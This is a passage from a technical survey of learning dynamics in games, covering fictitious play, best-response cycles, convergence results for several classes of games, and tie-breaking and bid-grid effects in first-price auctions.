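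The results partly favoured learning. In the unstable game with high stakes, people played Dumb less often and were farther from equilibrium than in the other three conditions. But the frequency of Dumb remained well above the zero that the exact cycle predicts. Two earlier experiments with three-action games, by Fang-Fang Tang in 2001 and by Jim Engle-Warnick and Ed Hopkins in 2006, had found no strong difference between stable and unstable equilibria.

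Benaïm and colleagues cite similar results from experiments on price competition, where average prices were close to a mixed equilibrium while the prices themselves kept cycling. A constant weight on recent play would produce this pattern. Studies that fit learning models to laboratory data also tend to find that people give recent rounds more weight, so classical fictitious play is probably a poor description of how people learn, whatever its merits as a numerical method.

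### Cycles in other games

With three players, two actions each are enough for a cycle. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If all three show heads, player 3 switches to tails, then player 2 follows, then player 1. Once all three show tails, player 3 switches back to heads. Fictitious play also approaches a six-sided cycle in this game, instead of the only equilibrium, in which everyone plays heads and tails with equal probability.

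The games of Shapley and Jordan have no pure equilibrium, but fictitious play can also cycle in a game that has several pure equilibria. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives an example in which two groups of academics choose among three doctrines, each with two versions. If both groups choose the same version of the same doctrine, each group gets 24, and the outcome is an equilibrium. If they choose different versions of the same doctrine, each group gets 6.

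From one particular start, the groups keep swapping versions, so they agree on the doctrine but never on the version. During a dispute over doctrine A, each version of A earns a group 15 per round on average against the other group's past choices, while doctrine B earns 18. Eventually both groups move to B in the same round, start the same kind of dispute there, and later move on to C and back to A. If tₖ is the length of the kth dispute, then

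tₖ₊₂ = 6tₖ₊₁ − 5tₖ.

The disputes last 2, 14, 74 and 374 rounds, and the ratio of successive lengths approaches five. If the groups happen to agree once in the middle of a dispute, they agree forever and the cycle ends. Foster and Young note that a slight change in the payoffs would also break the cycle.

Foster and Young therefore construct another coordination game, in which two people choose horses on a merry-go-round. Both most want to ride side by side, but from some starting points they chase each other around the circle forever. In the version with seven pairs of horses and two extra actions that set up the chase, the 20 listed stages lengthen from 8 rounds to 99,719. Random starts are a more natural remedy in coordination games than in Shapley's game, because agreement is stable once the players reach it. Foster and Young also describe a method that works in such games with probability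 one, in which each player remembers only a limited number of recent rounds and best-responds to a small random sample of them.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a general test for whether a proposed cycle is stable, meaning that play from every starting point in some open region follows the cycle and approaches the same limit. They track the total payoff that each action would have earned so far. These totals grow at constant rates between switches, so the totals at one switch are a matrix times the totals at the previous switch. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches in one turn of the cycle gives a single matrix M for that turn.

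A cycle is stable if M has a real eigenvalue larger in absolute value than all the others, and the totals in its eigenvector make the players follow the cycle, spending a positive time at each step. That eigenvalue is then greater than 1, and each turn of the cycle lasts that many times as long as the one before. In Shapley's zero-one game it is θ⁶, or about 9.9. The test runs in polynomial time, but someone must first propose a cycle, and a cycle can visit the same cell several times in each turn.

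The order of the payoffs is enough to prove that some cycles are stable. Biggar and Papadimitriou use a graph in which an arrow runs from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player would gain by making that change. They prove that a cycle is stable if no arrows lead out of it. This result covers Shapley's general class and Jordan's game, with no need to calculate run lengths. They also prove that the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which an action's share grows when it earns more than the average. So these cycles do not arise only because exact best responses jump from one action to another.

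Cycles of four steps, which involve two players with two actions each, are an exception because the frequencies converge to an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a result by Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström for two-player games in which every action has positive probability in equilibrium. If continuous-time fictitious play in such a game repeats a stable cycle of more than four steps, the frequencies do not converge.

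Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, measure how common cycles are when two players with n actions each take turns playing undamped best responses. If all payoffs are independent random numbers and n is large, the expected number of pure equilibria is about 1, and the expected number of six-step cycles like Shapley's is about 1/3. The expected total number of cycles, counting pure equilibria as two-step cycles, grows like ½ ln n. The longest cycle typically has a length of order √n. In games where both players always receive the same payoff, the only cycles are the pure equilibria.

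Fictitious play can converge even in a game with a six-step cycle, so these counts do not measure how often it fails. Large random zero-sum games have just as many six-step cycles as games with independent payoffs, but by Robinson's theorem fictitious play converges in all of the zero-sum games.

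## Games in which convergence is proved

Most convergence proofs for repeated best response find a quantity that play can push in only one direction. A cycle returns to its starting point, so it cannot lower such a quantity on every turn. Four large classes of games have proofs of this kind, but the proofs do not all cover the same methods:

| Class | Undamped, all at once | Undamped, one at a time | Constant weight | Fictitious play | Actions |
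|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | can cycle | can cycle | ends near equilibrium if the weight is small | converges | finite or compact |
| Potential | can cycle or diverge | converges | converges one at a time | converges in finite games | finite, or compact with a strictly concave potential |
| Strategic complements with a single equilibrium | converges | converges | converges | converges | compact |
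| Contraction | converges | converges | converges | converges | can be unbounded |

### Zero-sum games

Robinson's theorem applies to fictitious play in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, including Bayesian games with finitely many types, because each function from types to actions can be treated as a single action in a larger finite game. *Fictitious play for continuous games* (Danskin, 1954) extended the proof to continuous payoffs on compact action sets. *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (Danskin, 1981) allows for errors in the best responses, which a program usually finds only approximately.

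The reason for convergence is easiest to see in continuous time. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, consider a payoff U(x, y) that player 1 wants to raise and player 2 wants to lower. Let x̂ be player 1's best response to y, and ŷ player 2's best response to x. Player 1 could gain U(x̂, y) − U(x, y) by deviating, and player 2 could gain U(x, y) − U(x, ŷ). The total gain is

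v = U(x̂, y) − U(x, ŷ).

In the best-response dynamics, x moves at the rate x̂ − x and y at the rate ŷ − y. Consider how this changes U(x̂, y). Since x̂ is already the best choice, a small shift in x̂ has no first-order effect, and only the movement of y matters. If U is convex in y, it lies above its tangents, so U(x̂, y) rises at a rate of at most

U(x̂, ŷ) − U(x̂, y).

If U is concave in x, the same reasoning shows that U(x, ŷ) rises at a rate of at least

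U(x̂, ŷ) − U(x, ŷ).

Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels U(x̂, ŷ) and leaves

dv/dt ≤ −U(x̂, y) + U(x, ŷ) = −v.

The total gain v therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−t). In a finite game with mixed strategies, v falls at exactly this rate because U is linear in each player's probabilities.

The cancellation is what fails in Shapley's game. There the two players have separate payoffs U₁ and U₂. If W is the sum of what their best responses earn, the same calculation gives

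dW/dt = U₁(x̂, ŷ) + U₂(x̂, ŷ) − W.

In a zero-sum game, the first two terms add up to zero. On Shapley's cycle they always add up to 1, so W approaches 1. Play on the cycle cannot approach the equilibrium, because W is 2/3 there.

Hofbauer and Sorin assume that U is continuous and that both strategy sets are compact, convex and finite-dimensional. A continuum of types makes the strategy space infinite-dimensional, but the theorem applies if a program stores one action for each type on a grid. Because U is concave in x and convex in y, players can average actions directly, without using mixed strategies.

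Hofbauer and Sorin carry the continuous-time result over to discrete rounds by showing that play with small steps stays close to a continuous path. Play therefore converges under fictitious play and under any other weights that decrease to zero and have an infinite sum. For a small constant weight, they show only that play ends up near the equilibria. Convergence cannot be expected in general in that case, because play with a constant weight never converges in matching pennies.

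In some zero-sum games, play with a constant weight converges exactly to the equilibrium. One example is U(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, where x and y can be any real numbers. The best responses are x̂ = 2y and ŷ = −2x, so undamped play doubles its distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) in every round. In continuous time, v is 5(x² + y²)/2 and falls like e^(−2t). In discrete rounds, play converges for any constant weight below 0.4 because the best responses change smoothly. The strategies are unbounded, so convergence does not always require compactness, but without compactness a best response may not exist.

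If a zero-sum game has many equilibria, fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria but may never settle on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games like this one, where the entries are player 1's payoffs:

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium player 2 chooses Safe, and player 1 can choose Top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's frequency of Top is strictly between these limits, player 2 keeps choosing Safe. Both rows give player 1 the same payoff against Safe, so the row that was better against player 2's past play stays better, and player 1 repeats it until the frequency of Top leaves the range. Player 2 then switches to Left or Right for a few rounds, which makes the other row better. The frequency of Top therefore swings between about 1/4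 and 3/4 forever. Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this when a player starts outside the equilibrium set, the set has positive measure, and every equilibrium strategy in it uses all of that player's actions. The gain from deviating still goes to zero, so a program that stops when this gain is small will still stop.

Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proves convergence for another class of two-player games, in which one player has only two actions and neither player's payoffs contain certain kinds of ties. He plots the probability of that player's first action horizontally and its payoff advantage over the second vertically. The path of play moves right above the horizontal axis, where the first action is better, and left below it. Paths in this plane cannot cross, so a path that did not converge would have to approach a closed loop. Berger shows that any such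 loop would imply another with fewer corners, and eventually one with four, which is impossible. His proof is for continuous time, and he says that it extends to discrete rounds. Few Bayesian games belong to this class, because a player with two types and two actions already has four pure strategies.

### How slow fictitious play can be

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the total gain from deviating in a zero-sum game falls at least as fast as 1/√t. The best general bound, which follows from Robinson's proof, is much weaker. For a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, it is of order

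t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

When each player has ten actions, the exponent is −1/18, so under the bound a tenfold reduction in the gain could take 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. In Bayesian games, the number of pure strategies grows so quickly with the number of types that the bound is almost useless for estimating how fast play converges.

Karlin's rate occurs in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players always make the same choices, and let h be the highest total payoff any single action would have earned over the first t rounds. The two players' combined gain from deviating is then 2h/t. Each cycle through the three actions raises h by about 1 but takes nine more rounds than the previous cycle. After q cycles, h is of order q and t is of order q², so the gain is of order 1/q, or 1/√t.

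In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan disproved the version of the conjecture that allows any tie-breaking, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, two players each choose one of n numbers, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit if the numbers match. Daskalakis and Pan slow convergence to a rate of t^(−1/n) by choosing carefully among tied actions. They build the slow sequence for three numbers by inserting long stretches of the slow sequence for two, and build the sequences for larger n in the same way. But in 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate in the same game if each player breaks ties by a fixed order.

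That left open whether the conjecture holds without such manipulation. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* shows that it does not, using a 10×10 game in which the rate is t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for about t^(2/3) rounds and then moves to the next, where payoffs from earlier rounds have undone the progress. After k of these stages, t is of order k³ and h is of order k², so the gain is of order 1/k.

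In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show that no universal rate of this kind exists. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gain falls like t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. Each game contains the previous one, plus new actions that reset the comparison between the old ones so that another long stretch of slow play can start. In the game for k = 8, which has 76 actions per player, reducing the gain tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. The three researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof.

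These games are specially built. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations on zero-sum games with random payoffs suggested Karlin's rate. Abernethy and colleagues list two open questions: which properties of a game guarantee that rate, and whether convergence in n×n games without ties can be as slow as t^(−1/n), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Potential games

A potential game has a function Φ of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes her action. If players move one at a time and only when they gain, Φ rises with every move, so play cannot return to an earlier profile. With finitely many actions, play must eventually stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Shapley developed this theory in 1996 and proved that fictitious play also converges in finite potential games. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower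 Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Panageas and colleagues that fictitious play can take exponential time to converge in these games.

The argument also holds when players have private information. If the game has a potential Φ for every combination of types, the average of Φ over types is a potential for the players' strategies.

With continuous actions, Φ could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts without reaching its maximum. Tong and colleagues rule this out for their lending game, in which each bank divides a limited budget among borrowers. The budgets make the strategy set compact, and Φ is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum, which is the only equilibrium. They show that when Φ is D below its maximum, some bank can raise it by at least a constant times D². If the bank that can gain most always moves next, Φ cannot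 level off below its maximum, because near any lower level the next move would still raise it by at least a fixed amount.

The theorem also holds for damped best response with any constant weight w up to and including 1. Since Φ is concave, a bank that moves a share w of the way to its best response achieves at least a share w of the improvement. Tong and colleagues also prove convergence in continuous time, and convergence with probability one when the next bank to move is chosen at random, provided that each bank's chance of moving never falls below some fixed positive level.

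None of this covers simultaneous best responses. With a single borrower, the lending game is the quantity-setting game with a cap on each firm's output, and four firms in that game overshoot. Its potential, when all costs are equal, is

Φ = A Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ² − Σ qᵢqⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of firms. Set A = 1 and start from zero output. If one firm moves to its best response of 0.5, Φ rises from 0 to 0.25. If all four do so at once, Φ falls to −0.5, far below its maximum of 0.4.

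*Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* finds that this is the normal outcome when two players receive the same payoff, an independent random number for each pair of actions. If there are enough actions, simultaneous undamped play almost always ends in a cycle of length two. With a probability of 99%, it takes at most 16 rounds to get there. As in the supply-chain game, recombining the strategies from the cycle gives two equilibria. In simulations with three or more players, simultaneous play reached an equilibrium with a probability that approached 1 as the number of actions grew. The example with four firms shows that this is not a general rule for potential games with continuous actions.

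### Strategic complements

Actions are strategic complements if each player does best to raise her action when the others raise theirs. The prices of two competing shops are often strategic complements, since a higher price at one shop makes a higher price more profitable at the other. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed around 1990 that play in such games stays within a range that keeps narrowing.

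Suppose every action lies between a lowest and a highest one. One strategy is at least as high as another if it gives at least as high an action for every type. Let L₀ be the profile in which everyone always chooses the lowest action, L₁ the best response to L₀, L₂ the best response to L₁, and so on. L₁ is at least as high as L₀ because L₀ is the lowest profile. Best responses rise with the others' actions, so L₂ is at least as high as L₁, and the sequence rises or stays the same at each step. Similarly, the sequence of best responses H₀, H₁, H₂, … that starts from the highest actions falls or stays the same at each step.

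Any other starting profile lies between L₀ and H₀. Its best response lies between L₁ and H₁, the next one between L₂ and H₂, and so on. The sequences Lₙ and Hₙ converge because they are monotone and bounded. If payoffs are continuous, their limits are the lowest and highest equilibria. If the game also has only one equilibrium, the two limits are equal, and every path converges to that equilibrium.

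The argument also works for turn-taking, damping and fictitious play. Every new best response is at least L₁, and the weight on the starting strategy shrinks toward zero, so the average eventually lies above L₁ or arbitrarily close to it. From then on, best responses are at least about L₂, and the argument repeats. Milgrom and Roberts treated a wide class of learning procedures this way.

The example of two partners who each want to put in twice the other's effort shows why the conditions matter. Their efforts are complements, but without an upper limit they grow forever. With a limit of 1, there are two pure equilibria, one where both put in 0 and one where both put in 1. The squeeze then rules out no effort level between 0 and 1. If one partner starts at 0 and the other at 1, simultaneous undamped play swaps their efforts in every round.

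Quantities in the market example are the opposite of complements, because a firm produces less when its rivals produce more. With two firms, one can reverse the order of the second firm's actions, so that a "higher" action means lower output. Each firm's best response then rises with the other's action, and the theorem applies. This does not work with three or more firms, because at least two of them must be ordered in the same direction, and each of those two still produces less when the other produces more.

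### Contractions

The simplest proof applies when players respond only weakly to one another. Let |x − y| be the distance between two profiles, for example the largest difference in any player's action at any type. The best-response map is a contraction if there is a number κ below 1 such that

|BR(x) − BR(y)| ≤ κ · |x − y|

for all x and y. Each undamped round then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most κ. Two equilibria cannot coexist, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. Compactness is unnecessary, since by Banach's fixed-point theorem a contraction on a complete space has a fixed point even if the space is unbounded.

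With an update weight of w, the distance shrinks by a factor of at most

1 − w(1 − κ).

Damping therefore cannot cause divergence here, but it lowers the guaranteed speed of convergence. When fictitious play averages the actions, the distance to equilibrium falls at least as fast as t^(−(1−κ)), up to a constant factor. Suppose two partners each do best by putting in half the other's effort, so κ is 1/2. If both start at 1, ten undamped rounds bring their efforts below 0.001. After 100 updates of fictitious play, their efforts are still about 0.11.

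In the quantity-setting game with n firms, κ is (n − 1)/2, so the condition holds only when there are two firms. If products are only partly interchangeable, κ is (n − 1)γ/2, and the condition holds with four firms when γ is below 2/3. A contraction guarantees convergence from every starting point, whereas the eigenvalue test describes behaviour only near an equilibrium.

In some games, the best response is insensitive to the other players' actions only near the equilibrium. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study equilibria that persist under every small change in the gradients of the payoffs. They prove that these equilibria lie at extreme points of the action space, such as the corners of a square, where moving in any permitted direction immediately lowers a player's payoff. If each player's payoff is also concave in her own action,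 her best response stays the same when the others change their actions slightly. Then κ is zero near the equilibrium, and one undamped round from a nearby profile reaches it. A trivial example is a market in which every firm's cost is well above any possible price. The result does not apply to bids such as v/2, which are not at the edge of the permitted range.

### Why first-price auctions fall outside

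A first-price auction is not zero-sum. If both bidders halve their bids, the same bidder wins and pays less, so the bidders as a group are better off.

It is not a potential game either. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1. They start with bids of 0.2 and 0.4, and then change their bids one at a time:

| Move | Bids afterwards | Gain to the bidder who moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 raises her bid to 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
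| Bidder 2 raises his bid to 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bidder 1 returns to 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 returns to 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.4 |

The bids are back where they started, so a potential would be unchanged, but the gains add up to 1. The uniform auction with private values also fails this test.

Bids are not strategic complements either. Suppose a rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The best bid for a bidder with value 0.8 is then 0.4, which wins for certain. If the rival moves the upper half of his bids above 0.8, her best bid falls to 0.2, which wins half the time. But if the rival bids mV + c, as in the earlier calculation, her best bid is (v + c)/2, which rises with c.

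The contraction condition fails because the best bid depends on how many of the rival's bids lie just above one's own. That number depends on the slope of the rival's bidding curve as well as its height. A small ripple in the curve hardly changes its height but can greatly change its slope, and therefore greatly change the best response.

Iteration can still converge in particular auctions, as it does from truthful bids in the uniform case. But the general theorems for these four classes do not apply, so a proof has to use the details of the auction.

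### Limits on every learning rule

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) examine whether any rule that varies continuously with the current mixed strategies could converge to equilibrium in every finite game. This excludes exact best response, which can jump when the strategies change slightly, but Shapley's game already shows that best response does not converge in every game.

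A theorem from 2023 gives a 3×3 game in which no rule converges to exactly the set of equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that this game has unusual coincidences in its payoffs, and that the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, which treats all equilibria in a connected set alike. Without these two features, the impossibility disappears. A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it converges from every starting point, but it is useless for computing equilibria because it requires knowing the equilibrium beforehand.

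They therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computation. A rule is locally tractable if a computer can work out each step in polynomial time, even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. They conjecture that a locally tractable rule that converges in every game would imply P = PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest of them. If P = PPAD, every problem in the class would have a polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture is open, and Biggar and colleagues give reasons why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to settle it.

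They do prove a weaker result about the kind of argument used for zero-sum and potential games, which relies on an easily computed measure of progress, such as the total gain from deviating or the potential. If some locally tractable rule improved such a measure at every step, in every game, until play reached an equilibrium, then PPAD would equal CLS, a class of problems that one can solve by steadily improving such a measure. No proof of this type can therefore cover all games unless the two classes are equal.

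## Outbidding, ties and missing best responses

When many of a rival's types make the same bid in a first-price auction, a slightly higher bid beats all of them at once, so a tiny increase can turn a likely loss into a certain win. If bids can be any real number, there is no smallest bid above the shared one, so there is no best response. If bids must lie on a grid, the best response is often one step higher, and repeated best responses climb one step per round.

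### A best response that does not exist

Truthful starting bids lead to the equilibrium of the uniform auction in one round. If both bidders instead start from v/4, neither bids more than 1/4, and the best response is min(v/2, 1/4). Everyone with a value of at least 1/2 then bids exactly 1/4, so half of the types make the same bid.

In the next round, a bidder with a value v below 1/2 can bid v/2 and earn v²/2, or bid just over 1/4, win for certain and earn almost v − 1/4. The second option is better if

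v − 1/4 > v²/2,

which holds for v above 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.293. Bidders with values above 1/2 also want to bid just over 1/4. With a value of 1, a bid of 0.26 earns 0.74 and a bid of 0.251 earns 0.749. The payoff approaches 0.75 as the bid falls towards 1/4, but at 1/4 itself the bidder ties with half of the types and earns only 0.5625.

Bosshard and colleagues allow for this in their definition of ε by measuring the gain from deviating against the supremum of the possible payoffs, which exists even when no bid attains it. They also point out that the problem can arise even when values are smoothly distributed, because any flat stretch in a strategy gives many types the same bid.

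In some auctions the missing best response leaves the game without any equilibrium. Shen, Wang and Zuo (2019), in *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions*, give an example from Eric Maskin and John Riley. Buyer 1 has a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, buyer 2 always has a value of 1, and nobody bids above their value. If buyer 2 always bids 1, buyer 1 with a value of 2 wants to make the lowest bid above 1, which doesn't exist. If buyer 2 sometimes bids less, the lowest bid either buyer makes is below 1. If both make that bid with positive probability, each would rather bid slightly more, and if only one does, that bid always loses. Maskin and Riley fix this by holding a second-price auction among the tied bidders, so that buyer 1 can bid exactly 1 and still win.

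Restricting bids to a grid can also restore an equilibrium. In an example from *Non-Price Equilibria in Markets of Discrete Goods* (2011), Alice is known to value an item at 1 and Bob at 2, and ties go to Alice. No pure equilibrium exists when bids are continuous, but if bids must be in whole cents, it is an equilibrium for Alice to bid 1.00 and Bob to bid 1.01.

### The climb on a grid

Suppose bids in the uniform auction must be multiples of 0.05, while values remain continuous and a coin toss settles ties. Against v/4, everyone with a value above 0.45 now bids 0.25, which is 55% of types. If both bidders then keep replacing their strategies with best responses, the highest bid rises by one step in each of the next four rounds. In the sixth round it drops back to 0.25, and the climb starts again:

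| Highest bid | Share of types making it, first climb | Second climb | Third climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| 0.35 | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.40 | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.45 | 31% | 27% | 25% |

Bids stop climbing and fall back because fewer types can profit from outbidding as the price rises. The others drop to lower bids and cluster there. By the fifth round, 31% of types bid 0.45 and 37% bid 0.20. A bid of 0.25 then beats 69% of types. Even a bidder with a value of 1 earns more from that bid, about 0.52, than the 0.50 she would earn from a certain win at 0.50. So nobody bids 0.50, and everyone with a value above about 0.39 bids 0.25.

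This grid game does have a pure equilibrium, by Athey's theorem for finitely many actions and continuously distributed types. The iteration fails to find it because the best response to the latest cluster of bids creates another cluster. On a finer grid, bids would take more rounds to climb by the same amount.

This pattern depends on the jump in the chance of winning. *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders* (2025) studies two bidders whose expected payoffs vary continuously with both bids. Each bidder's best response never falls when the rival bids more, so the bids move in one direction and converge to the only equilibrium.

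### Undercutting cycles

Economists know the same pattern, in reverse, from price competition. In an Edgeworth cycle, firms undercut each other until the price war becomes too costly, then one raises its price and the undercutting resumes. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) takes this description from a 1988 article by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Francis Edgeworth's own 1925 account described "perpetual motion" more than a regular cycle.

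In a simple example, two shops with no costs charge whole-number prices up to 10. Each has one loyal customer who buys at any of these prices, and three other customers buy from the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices are equal. A shop whose rival charges p earns 4(p − 1) by undercutting by 1, 2.5p by matching, and 10 by charging its loyal customer the full price. Undercutting is best when p is 4 or more, and charging 10 is best when p is lower. If the shops take turns responding, the price therefore falls from 10 to 3, and then one shop returns to 10. *Model of spatial competition on discrete markets* (2022) finds the same rule in its model, where firms undercut by one step until the price reaches a threshold and then jump to the highest price.

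If the shops could charge only 5 or 10, they would have no reason to move from 10, because matching earns 25 and undercutting earns only 20. A coarse grid can therefore stop the cycle by making undercutting less profitable than matching. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) reports this effect in simulations. Repeated best responses reached an equilibrium with price steps of 5 and 0.8 but cycled with steps of 0.02, for which the model has no equilibrium in fixed prices.

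Online advertisers have produced the rising version in practice. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined bids on Overture, a search-advertising company, from June 2002 to June 2003. Advertisers paid their own bids for each click and could change them at any time. In their example, a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first then drops to the minimum of $0.05, which still buys the second-best position, and the second drops to $0.06. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords, and bidding software made it more pronounced. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* also reports evidence of such cycles, and in its model they can also occur in second-price auctions. These advertisers could see one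 another's positions and react within minutes, so their cycles are actual behaviour in a repeated auction, whereas the cycle in the uniform auction exists only in the computation.

### When values also lie on a grid

Putting values on the grid as well can remove the pure equilibrium. In *The importance of being discrete*, Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020) study auctions in which values and bids are both whole numbers from 0 up to some maximum, and all values are equally likely. They consider only equilibria in which no bidder uses a weakly dominated strategy. With two bidders and no payoff from ties, there are exactly two symmetric pure equilibria. Both bidders bid half their value, rounded down in one equilibrium and rounded up in the other. If ties are instead broken by a fair draw, no symmetric pure equilibrium exists when the number of values is odd. This fits Reeves and Wellman's result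 for nine values, where the exact equilibrium required some types to randomise.

With three bidders, a symmetric pure equilibrium may not exist even when tied bidders receive nothing. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon show that in any such equilibrium, bidders with values 2 and 3 must bid 1 and 2, and a bidder with value 4 must bid either 2 or 3. If all bidders with value 4 bid 2, each earns 2 × (3/S)², or 18/S², where S is the number of possible values, but could earn at least 25/S² by bidding 3 instead. If they all bid 3, each earns 16/S² but could earn 18/S² by bidding 2.

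Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, conclude that we should expect learning algorithms on a grid to approach a set of mixed strategies instead of a single pure strategy. They define a set that contains the outcomes of a common gradient method, and find that in many auctions this set shrinks towards the continuous equilibrium as the grid becomes finer.

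### An equilibrium that has to be mixed

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and bids can again be any real numbers. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1, the high type, cannot have a pure equilibrium bid. If the rival's high type always bids b and b is below 1/2, she does best to bid slightly more than b. If b is 1/2 or more, outbidding earns her no more than 1/2, and she can get almost 1/2 by bidding just above 0 and beating only the low type.

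The high type must therefore randomise. Let F(b) be the probability that she bids at most b. A bid of b beats the low type, who appears with probability 1/2, and beats the high type with probability F(b), so it earns

(1 − b) · (1/2 + F(b)/2).

She randomises only among bids that earn the same amount. Just above 0, a bid earns 1/2, because F(0) = 0. Setting the expression equal to 1/2 gives

F(b) = 1/(1 − b) − 1.

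This reaches 1 at b = 1/2, so the high type bids between 0 and 1/2. A bid of 1/2 already wins for certain, so with a higher bid she would only pay more. The density of her bids is 1/(1 − b)², which makes a bid near 1/2 four times as likely as one near 0. The same equilibrium appears in *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*, and Shen and colleagues give it for values of 1 and 2, where every bid is higher by 1.

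Shen and colleagues restate a result of Maskin and Riley that no bidder puts positive probability on any single bid above the lowest winning bid, since a rival could profit by bidding slightly more. A strictly increasing strategy spreads the bids out without randomising when values are continuous, but bidders have to randomise to spread their bids when many of them have exactly the same value.

Iterated best response cannot settle on F because the high type makes a single bid with certainty in every round. With steps of 0.1 and a fair draw for ties, that bid rises one step at a time from 0.1 to 0.5, then returns to 0.1. Damping by averaging the bids also fails, since the result is still a single bid that a rival can outbid. Averaging the distributions of play can work. Fictitious play does this by adding one bid to the record each round, and the distribution of recorded bids can approach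 F even though the latest best response keeps changing.

### Three tie rules

Whether fictitious play approaches F on a grid depends on the tie-breaking rule. Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, tested three rules on this game. The first gives the item to nobody, the second gives an item to every highest bidder, and the third splits the item in half. Only the first produced a distribution close to F.

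Giving an item to every highest bidder removes the reason to outbid a rival, because matching the rival's bid is enough to win. If both high types bid the same b, each wins for certain and earns 1 − b. The best alternative is to bid 0, which ties with the low type and earns 1/2 on average. Any common bid from 0 to 1/2 is therefore an equilibrium. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon credit Paul Klemperer with observing that, under this rule, everyone bidding 0 whatever their values is an equilibrium.

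The failure of the even split is less obvious. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) analyses it in a smaller auction, in continuous time and with both bidders following the same strategy. The value is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and the allowed bids are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13.

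Near that equilibrium, her best response rotates from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.1 and back to 0.2. Let s be 60 times the payoff advantage of 0.2 over 0.3 at the moment when the best response changes from 0.1 to 0.2. One turn later, Heymann calculates, this number is

12s/(9s + 2).

When s is small, a turn multiplies it by about 6, so play moves away from the equilibrium. When s is above 10/9, a turn reduces it. Play therefore approaches a cycle with s = 10/9, on which the three frequencies pass through these corners:

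| Next best response | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Equilibrium | 31% | 23% | 46% |

The even split causes this because a bid can earn more when the rival makes the same bid more often. As the rival's high type bids 0.2 more often, a bid of 0.2 wins half of those ties, while a bid of 0.1 gains nothing. The advantage of 0.2 over 0.1 therefore grows until 0.3 becomes better than 0.2, because 0.3 beats all the rival's bids of 0.2.

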